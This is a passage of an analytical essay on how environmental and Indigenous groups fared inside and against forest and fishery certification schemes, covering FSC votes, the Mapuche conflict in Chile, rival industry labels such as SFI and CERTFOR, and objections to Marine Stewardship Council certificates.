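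The most controversial decision in Bali had civil society support. The Council had long refused to certify plantations that had replaced natural forest after 1994. Large majorities in every chamber, including 90% of the environmental chamber, voted to move this date to 2020. Supporters hoped that the prospect of a certificate would lead companies such as APP and APRIL to compensate communities and restore forests. The Rainforest Action Network, which campaigned against the change, said the two companies had together cleared more than two million hectares of Indonesian rainforest. Environmental members may have been wrong to accept this bargain.

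### Chile, where certification hardened opposition

Another failed proposal, listed in FSC's *Motions Outcome*, would have made certifiers check more often whether companies respect Indigenous peoples' rights. Respect for these rights is the third of the Council's basic principles, and it may have failed most seriously in southern Chile. In 2013, certifiers approved the plantations of the country's two largest forestry companies, Arauco and CMPC. Some of the companies' pine and eucalyptus stood on land that the Mapuche, an Indigenous people, had lost when the Chilean state annexed their territory in the 19th century.

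Maher, Pedemonte-Rojas and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Multistakeholder Initiatives in the Radicalization of Resistance*, studied what followed through 81 interviews, 41 days in the two provinces with the most conflict and 30 years of records. Many Mapuche moderates took up the militants' tactics, although the companies had expected dialogue with moderate groups to isolate the militants.

Their explanation begins with the Council's standard, which requires the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples. Some Mapuche understood this to mean that the companies would have to leave if the communities refused. A former priest in the town of Tirúa, who had taken part in the process, recalled that people expected the companies to go, "and then it turns out that they certify the company anyway". Local leaders who had asked for land said company representatives turned the discussion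 to jobs and timber contracts. Moderates also saw that groups occupying company land often got negotiations much faster, so they began occupying land too. A former director of the Council's Chilean branch said he and other board members resigned over the decision to certify plantations on ancestral land.

Certification was not the only cause. Police had killed Mapuche activists since 2002, a younger generation was reviving Mapuche culture and land claims, and the main militant organisation dates from 1998. Maher and colleagues have no comparable region without certified plantations. They credit the companies' engagement with a fall in violence after certification, but also report a steep rise in conflicts from 2014 and a much larger one after 2018. They interviewed only five community members who viewed the companies' social programmes favourably, partly because people who took part in those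 programmes had received death threats and were hard to reach.

Their evidence on disappointed expectations is stronger, because it does not come only from the companies' opponents. The head of the Council's Chilean branch told them that people were tired of meetings and that "we consult them but nothing changes afterwards". *The forest stewardship council in Chile* (Graf, 2024) also uses the country's forestry industry to argue that market-based regulation has systematic weaknesses.

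This is a different danger from co-optation. The certificate discredited negotiation and strengthened the people who had rejected it from the start, without winning over or quieting the Mapuche moderates. Civil society groups that negotiate an unenforceable consent clause in an international standard may therefore harm people who had no part in the negotiation.

### Panama, 2025

At the latest General Assembly, held in Panama City in October 2025, members voted on 36 motions and passed 16, according to FSC (2025). They rejected a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples, which would presumably have had its own veto. They also rejected a motion to strengthen the integrity of certification and another on auditors' expertise and accountability, according to FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025). The Council's public results do not break down the votes by chamber, so outsiders cannot tell who blocked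 these motions. Members did approve a roadmap for a digital system to track volumes of certified wood, three years after the economic chamber narrowly defeated mandatory tracing. The roadmap commits companies to much less than the 2022 motion would have, but its approval shows that a narrow veto need not be permanent.

Members also ended the 80% rule for intact forests. Zwerts, an individual member of the environmental chamber, proposed the change, and members from the economic and social chambers seconded it. FSC's *Moving Beyond Fixed Thresholds to Outcome-Based Conservation for Intact Forest Landscapes (IFLs)* (2025) allows companies to manage these forests if they maintain the forests' ecological integrity and monitor wildlife closely enough to detect damage from logging. Indigenous peoples will help decide whether an area has been classified correctly.

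Zwerts argued that the old rule protected very little because only 0.6% of the world's intact forest landscapes were certified. Governments had already designated some of these landscapes for logging, and he said that if a certified company could not work there, an uncertified or illegal one would. Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests* reports that his research in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, published in *Nature* in 2024, found that certified management benefited large mammals such as gorillas and elephants.

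This is a serious argument, but it depends on what would have happened otherwise, which probably varies from forest to forest. The case for taking a seat before a more pliable group does has the same dependence. The *Nature* study compared certified forests with uncertified ones, so it does not show how wildlife will fare under a looser certificate. The motion also replaced the thresholds immediately, while the Council's regional and national offices still had to write the new management and monitoring requirements.

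The signatories of the 2021 letter had complained that lobbying by logging interests had already severely weakened protection for intact forests. Greenpeace International had helped win that protection but no longer had a vote when members ended it. Its vote alone could not have stopped a motion that passed by an overwhelming majority. But the Council's rules favour groups that defend existing gains, and a group that leaves loses that advantage.

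### Companies that want to come back

The 2022 decision to accept plantations established before the end of 2020 made it possible for expelled companies to return. Under the Council's Remedy Framework, a company has to assess the damage it caused, consult the people affected and show an independent verifier that it has restored forests or paid compensation. According to Preferred by Nature (2025), a non-profit that also works as a certifier, about 5,000 people in Sumatra and Kalimantan are waiting for such remedies. A motion to tighten oversight of the process and give affected people more say was among those that failed in Panama. Soeprihanto (2025), in *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress*, had opposed it on behalf of Indonesian concession holders, arguing that new requirements would obstruct a process that was already working.

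APP's case depended on which companies belonged to its corporate group. The Council suspended APP's remedy process while it examined the company's ties to Paper Excellence, a large Canadian producer. Greenpeace Canada, one of the offices that had kept its membership in 2018, and the Indonesian group Auriga Nusantara had pressed the Council on the same question. The Council later lifted the suspension. In Rainforest Action Network's *Forest Stewardship Council Risks Reputation by Lifting Suspension*, a coalition of environmental groups objected that it had done so before finishing its investigation.

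In September 2025 the Council suspended APRIL's remedy process after a violent conflict in North Sumatra between protesters and staff of Toba Pulp Lestari, a company in the same corporate group. APRIL (2025) called the decision "premature". It then commissioned an independent investigation and an action plan, and on 3 June 2026 the Council accepted that it had met the conditions. But a few days earlier APRIL had announced that it would buy wood from companies reported to have cleared natural forest after 2020, and would relax its suppliers' cut-off date from 2015 to 31 December 2020. The Council therefore kept the suspension in place. FSC (2026) explained that APRIL's earlier commitments, including the 2015 date, had been an important reason for starting talks. Jong (2026) reports that environmental groups urged the Council to end the talks altogether.

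APRIL's new date is the one the Council adopted in Bali. The European Union's deforestation law uses the same date, so APRIL may have been following the law rather than the Council. Either way, environmental members had accepted the date to bring companies back, and their acceptance gave APRIL a respectable reason to lower its own standard.

Eco-Business' *Paper giant APRIL hires former FSC chief Kim Carstensen, eyes recertification* reported that APRIL has also hired Carstensen, who led the Council for more than 12 years, as a senior sustainability adviser. This does not show that he favoured the company while in office, but it gives a company seeking readmission advice from someone who knows how the Council makes decisions, an advantage that voting rules do not give Sumatran villagers.

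## Industry-sponsored rival labels in forestry

The Forest Stewardship Council's rules bind only the companies that want its label. Many timber companies and forest owners wanted something cheaper or more flexible, and within a decade they had created several labels of their own. A company that loses a vote in the Council can now threaten to switch labels, which weakens the groups that won the vote. The rival labels also make it possible to compare standards that critics helped to write with standards that industry wrote alone.

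### The Sustainable Forestry Initiative, PEFC and CERTFOR

The American Forest & Paper Association (AF&PA), the trade association of American timber and paper companies, adopted the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in October 1994, a year after the Council's launch. AF&PA wrote the rules and ran the programme itself. In fourteen pages of guidelines, it told members to protect streams, wildlife habitat and "special sites" but explicitly accepted fertilisers and herbicides, according to BuildingGreen's *Forest Products Industry Stretches for Sustainability* (1995). BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996) reports that critics objected to the programme's lack of independent certification.

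Some companies did not accept even these rules. AF&PA records that it made the programme a condition of membership in 1996, that it expelled 15 companies, and that ten others resigned, citing the programme as a reason.

AF&PA later gave up some control. According to Sampson's sympathetic history, *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program*, market research had shown that running the programme in-house hurt its credibility. From 1998 members could choose to hire outside auditors. In 2001 AF&PA handed the standard to a 15-member board, which became legally independent the next year. Conservation and environmental groups held a third of the seats, academic and professional experts another third, and industry leaders the rest.

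This looks like Selznick's formal co-optation, a seat without much power, but the new board did change the standard. Companies now had to make plans to protect known sites with imperilled species, and those that chose an outside audit had to publish a summary of the findings.

In Europe the initiative came from small forest owners, who complained that one set of rules could not suit every kind of forest. In 1999 organisations representing owners in 12 countries founded the Pan European Forest Certification Council, which renamed itself the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) after members from other continents joined. PEFC endorses national schemes that meet its general requirements, including SFI and CERTFOR. The Finnish and Chilean schemes can therefore differ considerably and both be endorsed.

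Forest owners governed PEFC at first, and associations of paper makers, woodworking firms and timber traders soon joined them. Social and environmental representatives entered the board in 2001, but PEFC opened full membership to international stakeholder organisations only after a review in 2008. PEFC says it gives each national body between one and seven votes, depending on the fees it pays, and each international stakeholder member one vote. When it had 51 national and 30 stakeholder members, the national bodies therefore held at least 63% of the votes. These bodies represent several hundred local groups, including some from outside the industry, but PEFC gives environmental groups no veto like the one that environmental members have in the Council.

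PEFC sometimes enforces its requirements on its own members. It suspended the Swiss scheme in 2005 for breaking three of them and readmitted it in 2006 after the Swiss made corrections, according to PEFC's *Caring for our forests globally*. PEFC now covers around 325 million hectares, more than any other certification system.

*Certification of Industrial Forest Plantations* (Paredes 2005) reports that a technology foundation, Fundación Chile, and the state forestry institute developed Chile's certification scheme, CERTFOR, with funds from the government's development agency, and that the timber industry's association, CORMA, helped to lead the work. A private non-profit corporation now runs it. World Rainforest Movement's *Chile*, a critical account, reports that CERTFOR's sponsors first tried to join the Forest Stewardship Council and turned to PEFC after the Council refused. PEFC endorsed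 the scheme in October 2004.

As written, the Chilean standard covers much the same subjects as the Council's. The 2015 version has nine principles, including ones on biodiversity, local communities, Indigenous people and labour relations (CERTFOR 2015). The standard also bars companies from replacing natural forest with plantations, and this ban became the most important test of whether the standard worked.

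### Do rival standards rise or fall?

*Governing Through Markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) treats the rivalry between the Forest Stewardship Council and industry-sponsored labels as a contest for legitimacy. The Council's supporters can use market pressure to get companies to adopt its rules, or the Council can change its rules to suit companies. People who fear a race to the bottom expect the Council to change its rules, because it has to keep attracting companies, and a company with a cheaper label available can demand concessions.

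Others expect competition to raise the weaker standard. A rival label is worth paying for only if retailers accept it, and campaigners will compare the two standards clause by clause, so the industry has to adopt some of the Council's rules to keep its buyers. SFI's move from self-reporting to outside audits and an independent board fits this account, since AF&PA made the change to gain credibility.

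Researchers disagreed for years about which effect was stronger, partly because they measured different things. In *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020) distinguished three ways a standard can be strict: it can cover many issues, make its requirements specific and mandatory, or set demanding levels, such as a small maximum size for clear-cuts. They compared SFI with the Council's American standard on 48 issues from 2008 to 2016.

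The two programmes covered nearly the same issues, and the number of issues hardly changed. Both standards became more specific and mandatory, but the Council's did so faster, so the gap between them grew. The Council's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's may have benefited them. The table lists some of the remaining differences.

| Issue | Council's American standard | SFI |
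|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples | Free, prior and informed consent, on public and private land | A written policy committing the company to respect their rights |
| Old-growth forest | Map and conserve it, and restore some where it would naturally occur | Support conservation programmes, with no duty to identify or restore it |
| Turning forest into other land uses | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions | No specific policy |
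| Public reporting and consultation | Public and private land | Public land only |

A company could truthfully tell a buyer that both SFI's standard and the Council's cover old-growth forest and Indigenous rights, although SFI's requirements are much weaker. This helps explain why an industry would match the Council's list of issues first, and it makes the number of topics covered a poor way to judge a standard.

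The comparison is good evidence against a race to the bottom in the written American standards, at least for those years. It also gives little reason to expect competition to close the gap. But it begins in 2008, after SFI's largest changes in governance and auditing, and ends before the Council's members relaxed their rules on plantations and intact forests. It doesn't cover how well auditors enforce the requirements. It also can't show what would have happened without SFI, when the Council's standard might have risen faster or attracted fewer companies.

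### A model of two competing labels

In *Competing Environmental Labels*, Fischer and Lyon (2014) examined how a rival label affects the environment when both labels are completely honest. This question was important by 2012 because the Forest Stewardship Council had certified 143 million hectares and schemes under PEFC had certified 232 million.

In their model, many companies sell a product to buyers who will pay more for greener production but cannot identify it without a label. The cost of each unit of environmental improvement differs between companies, and a company certifies if the price premium exceeds its cost of meeting the standard. Raising a standard therefore increases the improvement each certified company makes but reduces the number of companies that certify.

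An environmental group sets its label's standard to maximize total improvement, while an industry association sets its standard to maximize profit. If only one label exists, the group's standard is stricter than the association's would be, under most ordinary assumptions about how costs vary. If the association adds a weaker label alongside the group's, it sets a lower standard than it would if its label were the only one, because the firms that can improve most cheaply already use the group's label and the association designs its own for the rest.

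The rival label then changes the total improvement in up to three ways. Some companies switch from the strict label to the weak one, which reduces improvement. Others that would not have certified at all take the weak label, which increases it. The environmental group may also tighten or loosen its own standard in response.

An invented example shows how the balance can go wrong. Suppose a strict label requires 10 units of improvement and earns a company $100, while a weak label requires 4 units and earns $70. Of the industry's ten companies, two can improve for $3 a unit, six for $8 and two for $15.

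| Companies | Cost per unit | Improvement with the strict label only | Improvement with both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | $8 | 60 | 24 |
| 2 | $15 | 0 | 8 |
| **All 10** | | **80** | **52** |

The six companies in the middle row make $20 each from the strict label ($100 minus $80) and would make $38 each from the weak one ($70 minus $32), so they switch. The two expensive companies would lose money on the strict label but make $10 each on the weak one, so they join. All ten companies are now certified instead of eight, but improvement has fallen by a third.

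If two companies had the middle cost and six had the highest, the strict label alone would produce 40 units of environmental benefit and both labels together would produce 52, so the rival would help. Each company that switches to the weak label reduces the total by 6 units, and each newcomer adds 4. The weak label must therefore recruit three new companies for every two that switch to avoid a net loss.

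Fischer and Lyon give a numerical example in which costs are spread evenly across companies. The group's label attracts 15.6% of the market when it is the only one. After the industry label arrives, the group's share falls to 8.4% and the industry label takes 42.3%. The certified share of the market more than triples, but the total environmental improvement stays almost the same. A press release could therefore accurately report growth in certified production even though the environment had gained almost nothing.

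In Fischer and Lyon's simulations with other cost distributions, the rival label did harm when many companies could have met the strict standard at moderate cost. It tended to help when a few specialists could improve cheaply and most companies could not. Whenever the environmental group loosened its own standard in response, the environment was worse off than with the group's label alone. Fischer and Lyon suggest that a second label may be useful early in an industry's development and harmful later, once cheap methods have spread. A label for AI safety would presumably start in the early stage, but the model assumes many small companies and is a poor guide to a market with a few very large ones.

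The model omits several things that matter in forestry. It assumes buyers understand both labels perfectly, but a shopper who confuses them has little reason to pay extra for the stricter one. It also doesn't let the environmental group campaign against its rival, as the Council's supporters have done. Higher prices may not be the main reward for certification. Tricallotis, in *Evaluating native and plantation forest certification schemes in Chile*, interviewed people across the Chilean industry and found that companies reported no higher prices for certified products but did report keeping or gaining access to markets. The model can still apply if market access counts as part of the $100 or $70, but a single retailer can then change the result by refusing the weak label.

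### Chile, 1986 to 2011

Chile provides the best evidence of the rival schemes' actual effects. Companies there had been replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. At the start of the century, three arrangements meant to end this practice spread across the country at almost the same time.

Some companies chose the Forest Stewardship Council's label. Arauco and CMPC, the two largest, put most of their subsidiaries under CERTFOR. A third arrangement followed a campaign by ForestEthics, an American environmental group, which advertised in the *New York Times* against Chilean timber in September 2002 and urged shoppers to buy only wood with the Council's label. The retailer Home Depot then brought the companies and their critics together. In 2003 the two companies, Home Depot and ten environmental groups signed the Joint Solutions Project, in which Arauco and CMPC promised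 to stop clearing natural forest on their land. MASISA made a similar agreement in 2007, and by then the signatories owned 64% of Chile's plantations.

Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, compared the three. They combined land-use maps with property boundaries, company ownership and certification records to calculate how quickly each forestry company converted natural forest on its properties to plantation in 1986–2001 and 2001–2011. The properties held 329,000 hectares of natural forest in 1986, and their owners had converted 124,000 hectares of it by 2011.

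Companies chose whether to join a scheme, so a simple comparison of members and non-members would mislead. Heilmayr and Lambin matched properties in a scheme with similar properties outside it, based on features such as land quality, location and the likely profit from a plantation. They then compared how the rate of conversion changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if conversion fell from 3% to 2% a year on properties in a scheme and from 3% to 2.6% on similar properties outside it, the estimated effect of the scheme would be a reduction of 0.6 percentage points a year.

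The results below are for properties that took part in only one arrangement. The percentage cuts come from coverage of the study in Mongabay, an environmental news site.

| Arrangement | Part played by environmental groups | Fall in the annual conversion rate | Average cut in conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Stewardship Council | Helped write and vote on the rules | 0.87 points | 43% |
| Joint Solutions Project | Campaigned, then negotiated | 0.51 points | 20% |
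| CERTFOR | None in writing the standard | Not statistically significant | 16% |

All three arrangements prohibited conversion, so even a 43% cut fell well short of what they promised. The measured period began a few years before the promises took effect, which makes compliance look worse than it was. Together the arrangements saved only about 3,800 hectares. Their combined effect lost statistical significance when Heilmayr and Lambin allowed for similarities among properties owned by the same company, but the separate results for the Council and the Joint Solutions Project held up in all their checks.

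Properties in two or three schemes at once did no better than those in one, and sometimes did worse, possibly because the schemes interfered with each other. Heilmayr and Lambin found no sign that the companies had moved the clearing to neighbouring land.

They conclude that the more collaborative arrangements achieved better environmental results than the more confrontational ones, but say that three cases cannot establish that collaboration was the cause. The early adopters of the Council's label already had lower rates of conversion and were willing to work with environmental groups. The method removes constant differences between companies, but not differences in how their conversion rates would have changed without the label. Companies that planned to stop clearing forest anyway had a good reason to choose the Council's label.

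### Collaboration and co-optation in the Chilean results

The Council's properties did clearly better than CERTFOR's in the main analysis, although the two labels' written promises on conversion were roughly the same. If working with industry usually amounted to co-optation, the Council's properties should have done no better. On this evidence, the environmental groups that wrote a standard with Chilean companies seem to have won more protection for the forest than industry offered alone.

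CERTFOR, however, was the least collaborative arrangement because industry set out to show that it could regulate itself without civil society, not because there was confrontation within it. The study therefore compares schemes in which critics had a say with one in which they had none. It provides little evidence that a friendly tone works better than a hostile one, and the Joint Solutions Project, which began with hostile advertisements, also did better than CERTFOR.

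The campaign probably helped the Council too. Heilmayr and Lambin note that Arauco and CMPC first backed CERTFOR as an alternative, then sought the Council's certification after environmental groups kept criticising CERTFOR. Tricallotis attributes the change to pressure from international markets. Without ever joining the industry's scheme, the groups that refused to accept its label made it less useful to the companies, which then moved to a standard on which environmental groups could vote.

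The Chilean study's last map dates from 2011, two years before the Council's certifiers approved Arauco's and CMPC's plantations. The 43% cut therefore applies only to the smaller, more willing companies that joined earlier. A company that joins because its customers insist may behave differently.

*The impacts of forest certification for Chilean forestry businesses* (Tricallotis, Gunningham and Kanowski, 2018) describes what happened later, based on interviews with 72 people in different roles in the sector. It reports that certification ended clearing for plantations, led to some restoration of natural ecosystems and improved dialogue with communities, mainly at large companies. It also reports that the Council's standard was deepening changes that CERTFOR had begun. If so, the weaker label was partly a step towards the stricter one. A model in which companies make a single choice cannot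 capture this effect.

Certification did not settle disputes over Indigenous land or workers' rights. Satellite maps measure the loss of natural forest, but a Mapuche community that wants its land back may gain nothing from a company's promise to stop clearing trees. The Council's success on conversion did not prevent anger over its certificates in southern Chile, because the environmental groups and the Mapuche were asking for different things.

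CERTFOR, the Chilean scheme, continued after the companies moved to the Council. PEFC endorsed it again in October 2023, and a company can hold both certificates. Heilmayr and Lambin think competition may have improved CERTFOR. An early outside assessment found its protection of natural forests weak, but its final plantation standard clearly restricted converting those forests.

### The greenwashing complaints against SFI

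Environmental groups have criticized the rival labels almost since the labels began. In May 2001 dozens of groups, including Greenpeace International and several national branches of WWF, signed a joint statement, reprinted in San Diego Earth Times' *Behind the logo*, that recommended only the Forest Stewardship Council. The groups objected that industry and forest owners dominated PEFC and SFI, that both schemes lacked clear minimum thresholds, and that AF&PA's members could still choose to verify their own compliance. TTJ, a timber trade journal, reported that PEFC fiercely rejected the criticism. Some signatories had helped found the Forest Stewardship Council, so they were also defending their own label.

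In 2005 a group of organisations bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* attacking SFI, which asked "Isn't that like the fox guarding the henhouse?" A report by campaigners, *On The Ground 2011* (2011), collected 21 cases against PEFC and its members, including one headed "SFI Greenwash".

The most serious challenge came in Canada, which has about three-quarters of SFI's certified forest. In November 2022 the environmental law group Ecojustice, acting for eight environmental organisations, filed a complaint with the Competition Bureau, which enforces Canada's law against misleading advertising. The Bureau opened an inquiry. According to Corporate Knights' *Canada's biggest sustainable forest label has a clear-cutting problem*, the groups want SFI to stop calling its certification "sustainable", publish a correction and pay a $10 million fine.

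The complainants argue that the standard does not require particular results in the forest. Peter Wood, a forestry academic at the University of British Columbia who signed the complaint, says, for example, that a company must have a programme that "addresses" endangered species, but nobody has to show that it works. This fits Judge-Lord and colleagues' finding that SFI covered the same issues as the Council with fewer mandatory thresholds. Whether the word "sustainable" misleads buyers as a result is a separate legal question.

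SFI told Corporate Knights that the complaint "has no merit". In its reply to the Bureau, it said that industry holds only a third of the seats on its 18-member board and that conservation, Indigenous and social representatives hold the rest. SFI thus used these groups' participation in its legal defence, regardless of what they had won in the standard. It also argued that its methods are internationally recognised and that expert disagreement does not make them misleading.

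The complainants said they had never seen SFI refuse or remove a certificate because a company failed the standard. SFI replied that companies unable to meet new requirements had given up 19 certificates between January 2022 and June 2024. This figure suggests that the requirements exclude some companies, although giving up a certificate is different from losing it after an audit.

As of late April 2026, the Bureau had taken no enforcement action. Ecojustice's lawyer said the groups had heard nothing since one meeting soon after the inquiry began. The Bureau said the law required it to keep its work confidential.

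Canadian law changed while the complaint was pending. From June 2024, companies had to back up environmental claims with proper testing or internationally recognised methods, according to Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Greenwashing Provisions in the Competition Act* (2026). Parliament later narrowed these provisions, as MLT Aikins' *Federal Government Narrows Scope Of The Competition Act's Anti-greenwashing Provisions* (2026) reported in April. The narrower law should not end the complaint, which is older than both changes and relies on the general ban on false or misleading claims. Meanwhile, companies can keep selling wood and paper under SFI's label.

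## The Marine Stewardship Council and its objectors

Environmental groups can vote down proposals in the Forest Stewardship Council, but not in the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which runs the best-known label for wild-caught fish. They can instead formally object to a particular fishery's certificate. Groups have done so since 2001, and their record shows how much critics without a vote can achieve through a right of appeal.

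### A label founded by WWF and Unilever

WWF, the conservation organisation, and Unilever, then one of the world's largest seafood processors, set up the MSC in 1997. Unilever wanted to buy all its fish from sustainable sources by 2005, so it needed a credible way to identify them. Environmental groups, academics, seafood trade associations and retailers spent two years working out the criteria, according to *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013). The first fishery gained the right to use the MSC logo in March 2000.

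The standard's three principles are a healthy fish stock, low impact on the ecosystem and effective management. A certifier scores the fishery out of 100 on 28 indicators grouped under these principles. Each indicator must reach 60, and the average for each principle must reach 80. If an indicator scores between 60 and 80, the certifier attaches a condition that the fishery raise that score to 80 within five years. A fishery can therefore carry the label while still working on a serious weakness, such as catching too many turtles.

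A Board of Trustees approves the Marine Stewardship Council's standard. Environmental groups and the fishing industry take part through a Stakeholder Advisory Council, which can only advise. *MSC Board Approves New Fisheries Standard* (Perishable News, 2022) reports that the trustees consulted more than 1,000 stakeholders before unanimously approving a new version in June 2022. No outside group could have blocked it, so the arrangement resembles Selznick's formal co-optation. However, the fishing industry has no veto either, whereas timber companies used theirs to defeat mandatory tracing in the Forest Stewardship Council.

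### Who pays whom

A fishery chooses its certifier and pays for the assessment, which the MSC estimated at between $15,000 and $120,000 around 2012. Annual audits cost extra, and those for Alaska's large salmon fishery once cost $75,000. A certifier that approves a fishery can expect to earn these fees for years. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010), an article by several fisheries scientists, warned that lenient certifiers might therefore win more work.

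None of this money goes to the MSC, which instead charges companies a royalty for using its label, based on the volume of fish. These royalties grew from 7% of its budget in 2006 to 49.4%, or $10.2 million, in 2011, when most of the rest came from foundations. Critics see a conflict of interest, because a standard strict enough to exclude a very large fishery would cost the MSC royalties. Retailers added to the pressure to certify large fisheries. In 2006 Walmart pledged to buy all its wild-caught fish from MSC-certified fisheries within five years, which it could do only if many more large fisheries passed.

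The Marine Stewardship Council replies that it does not decide who is certified, receives nothing from assessments and earns royalties only when companies choose to use the label. This is a good answer to the charge that it sells certificates, but a weaker one to the charge about the standard, which the MSC does write. Still, royalties depend on retailers trusting the label, so the MSC would lose money if everyone passed. *Small is beautiful, but large is certified*, an academic comparison of the MSC's publicity with the fisheries it covers, reports that at the end of 2017 there were 210 certified fisheries, 76 that had left or lost their certificates and 44 that had failed their first assessment.

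### How an objection works

A seabird charity that thinks a certifier has scored a fishery too generously can object only if it has already taken part in the assessment, for instance by commenting on a draft or meeting the assessors, unless the certifier's own mistakes kept it out. Once the certifier publishes its final draft report, the charity has 15 working days to send a notice of objection in English. It must also pay a fee, which the MSC can waive in exceptional circumstances. The MSC cut the maximum fee from £15,000 to £5,000 in August 2010.

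Until 2025 the objection then went to an independent adjudicator, a lawyer rather than a scientist. The adjudicator first decided whether the objection had a reasonable chance of success and then encouraged the two sides to settle. If they could not, the adjudicator held a hearing and could dismiss the objection, uphold it or send the decision back to the certifier.

The charity could win by proving a serious procedural error, a factual mistake or a failure to consider important information. If it only disagreed with the score, it had to show that no reasonable certifier could have given that score on the evidence available. This test is very hard to meet, and it could favour certifiers even when newer evidence existed. In 2009 the campaign group Oceana and the Monterey Bay Aquarium objected to the certification of Pacific hake, a declining stock with record catch limits. A new stock assessment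 showed a greater risk than earlier ones, but the adjudicator ruled that the certifier could leave it out because it was published while the certifier was still at work.

SeaChoice (2019), a Canadian sustainable seafood group, told the MSC that most objections seemed to be about expert judgement, which the procedure did not address. The MSC's February 2025 reform did not fill this gap. Assurance Services International, which supervises certifiers, now investigates whether the certifier followed the rules and justified its scores. Objectors may not dispute the standard itself, and hearings take place only in exceptional cases.

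The reform does have advantages for small groups. According to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Changes to the MSC Objections Process*, a case should take two or three months instead of up to nine, and objectors should have less need for lawyers. Environmental groups and fishing companies sat on the working group that proposed improvements. ASI reviewed 50 past objections and agreed with the adjudicators in more than 95% of them. This will reassure people who trusted the adjudicators but worry critics who found them too lenient.

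The rule on taking part early matters as much as the fee. In December 2025 certifiers renewed the certificate for Alaska's bottom-trawled flatfish, and nobody objected. A representative of the conservation group SalmonState said this was because nobody in Alaska knew about it, according to Alaska Sporting Journal's *Alaska Organizations Call Out Marine Stewardship Council ‘Greenwashing’ Decision On Trawling* (2025). An industry representative replied that three people from SalmonState had met the assessors that April, as National Fisherman's *Recertification of flatfish fisheries as sustainable challenged* reported. If so, the group could probably have objected but missed its chance, as a small staff watching several assessments at once easily can.

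### What 46 contested assessments achieved

Christian and colleagues found 19 formal objections between 2001 and 2012, only one of which stopped a certificate. The table shows their results beside a later analysis from the Marine Stewardship Council's undated *The MSC objections procedure*.

| | Christian and colleagues | MSC's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cases counted | 19 objections | 46 completed assessments |
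| Fishery not certified | 1 | 2 |
| Assessment changed in some way | Not counted | About 4 in 5 |

Fisheries certified despite objections made up 12% of the certified fisheries with available data, but 35% of the certified catch. One Bering Sea pollock fishery accounts for more than half of that contested catch, so the 35% figure is a poor measure of how widespread the problems were.

The one successful objection in the 2013 review came from a government body, Marine Scotland, rather than a civil society group. Marine Scotland challenged a Faroese mackerel fishery after the Faroe Islands had left international talks and set their own catch limits. Scottish boats fish for the same mackerel. Industry groups have also used the procedure against competitors. The At-Sea Processors Association, which represents American pollock companies, persuaded an adjudicator to send the approval of a Russian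 pollock fishery back to the certifier.

Several of the review's contributors worked for groups that had lodged objections, including Greenpeace, Oceana and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC). They conclude that the principles are too lenient. Their count is easy to check, but it does not establish this on its own, because poor objections also fail.

The MSC's figures, which add what the review left out, show that an objection hardly ever stops a certificate but often changes a score or a condition. European environmental groups objected to the North Sea brown shrimp fishery and settled before a hearing, after the fishery promised further steps to protect habitats and collect better data on unwanted catch. In Chile, objectors worried that fishing gear would kill albatrosses, and the hake fishery accepted measures such as a device that keeps cables underwater, away from the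 birds. In Gamson's terms, these groups won new advantages, though modest ones. The MSC does not say how many of its other "changes" mattered this much, and a corrected score that requires nothing of the fishery might count as a change.

### WWF as founder and critic

WWF promotes the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) label but also challenges some MSC certificates. According to *Drawing the line between sustainable and unsustainable fish*, WWF treats MSC-labelled fish as sustainable regardless of what its own assessment method would find, and it judges its business partners partly by how much labelled fish they sell. Eight of the 25 experts interviewed for that study criticised this approach, saying it favoured big companies over small producers.

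Yet WWF branches took part in three of the 19 early objections, against New Zealand hoki, North Sea plaice and Surinamese shrimp. The certifiers' decisions stood in all three. In 2015 WWF and the International Pole and Line Foundation, which promotes tuna caught one at a time, objected to a Spanish company's tuna fishery in the Indian Ocean. The fishery failed to win a certificate then but succeeded in 2018.

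These objections are good evidence that founding the MSC did not silence WWF. But WWF has little leverage if it keeps telling retailers to buy labelled fish after losing an objection. Greenpeace International weakened its exit from the Forest Stewardship Council in the same way.

The latest dispute concerns Antarctic krill, small crustaceans that whales, penguins and seals eat. ASOC objected when the krill company Aker BioMarine first sought the label in 2009, but its objection failed. In early 2026 the certifier recommended renewing the certificate of Aker's former fishing business, now called the QRILL Company, along with two other firms. ASOC and WWF-UK both objected.

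WWF (2026) argued that boats were taking too much krill from small areas where whales feed. A rule that spread the catch more widely lapsed in 2024. In 2025 the fleet reached its annual limit of 620,000 tonnes early for the first time, and it did so again in 2026. WWF-UK called for a moratorium on krill fishing and a review of the certificate. In Ohlemeier's *Antarctic Krill Fishery Behind Aker BioMarine’s Krill Ingredients Recertified by the MSC* (2026), the company argues that the limit amounts to about 1% of the krill in the area, that observers sail on every trip and that its boats stay away from penguin colonies in the breeding season. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a small share of the total can still be a large share of what one colony or group of whales depends on.

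ASI cleared the renewal on 6 November, and the fishery received a new five-year certificate six days later, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic krill fishery receives sustainability certification despite concerns* (2026). ASOC's objection led to two new conditions, according to *La pesquería de kril antártico vuelve a obtener el sello de sostenibilidad*, from the Spanish news site El Tambor. As in this case, objections generally change the terms of a certificate much more often than they prevent one.

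ASOC also has a financial connection with the company it opposed. Aker pays for a fund for research on Antarctic wildlife that the two set up in 2015. SeafoodSource's *Aker, NGO coalition to continue research collaboration* reports that both sides want to continue working together. ASOC's director, Claire Christian, who led the 2013 review, said she disagreed with the certifier's analysis, not with Aker. The fund did not stop ASOC from objecting, though outsiders cannot tell whether it affected the tone.

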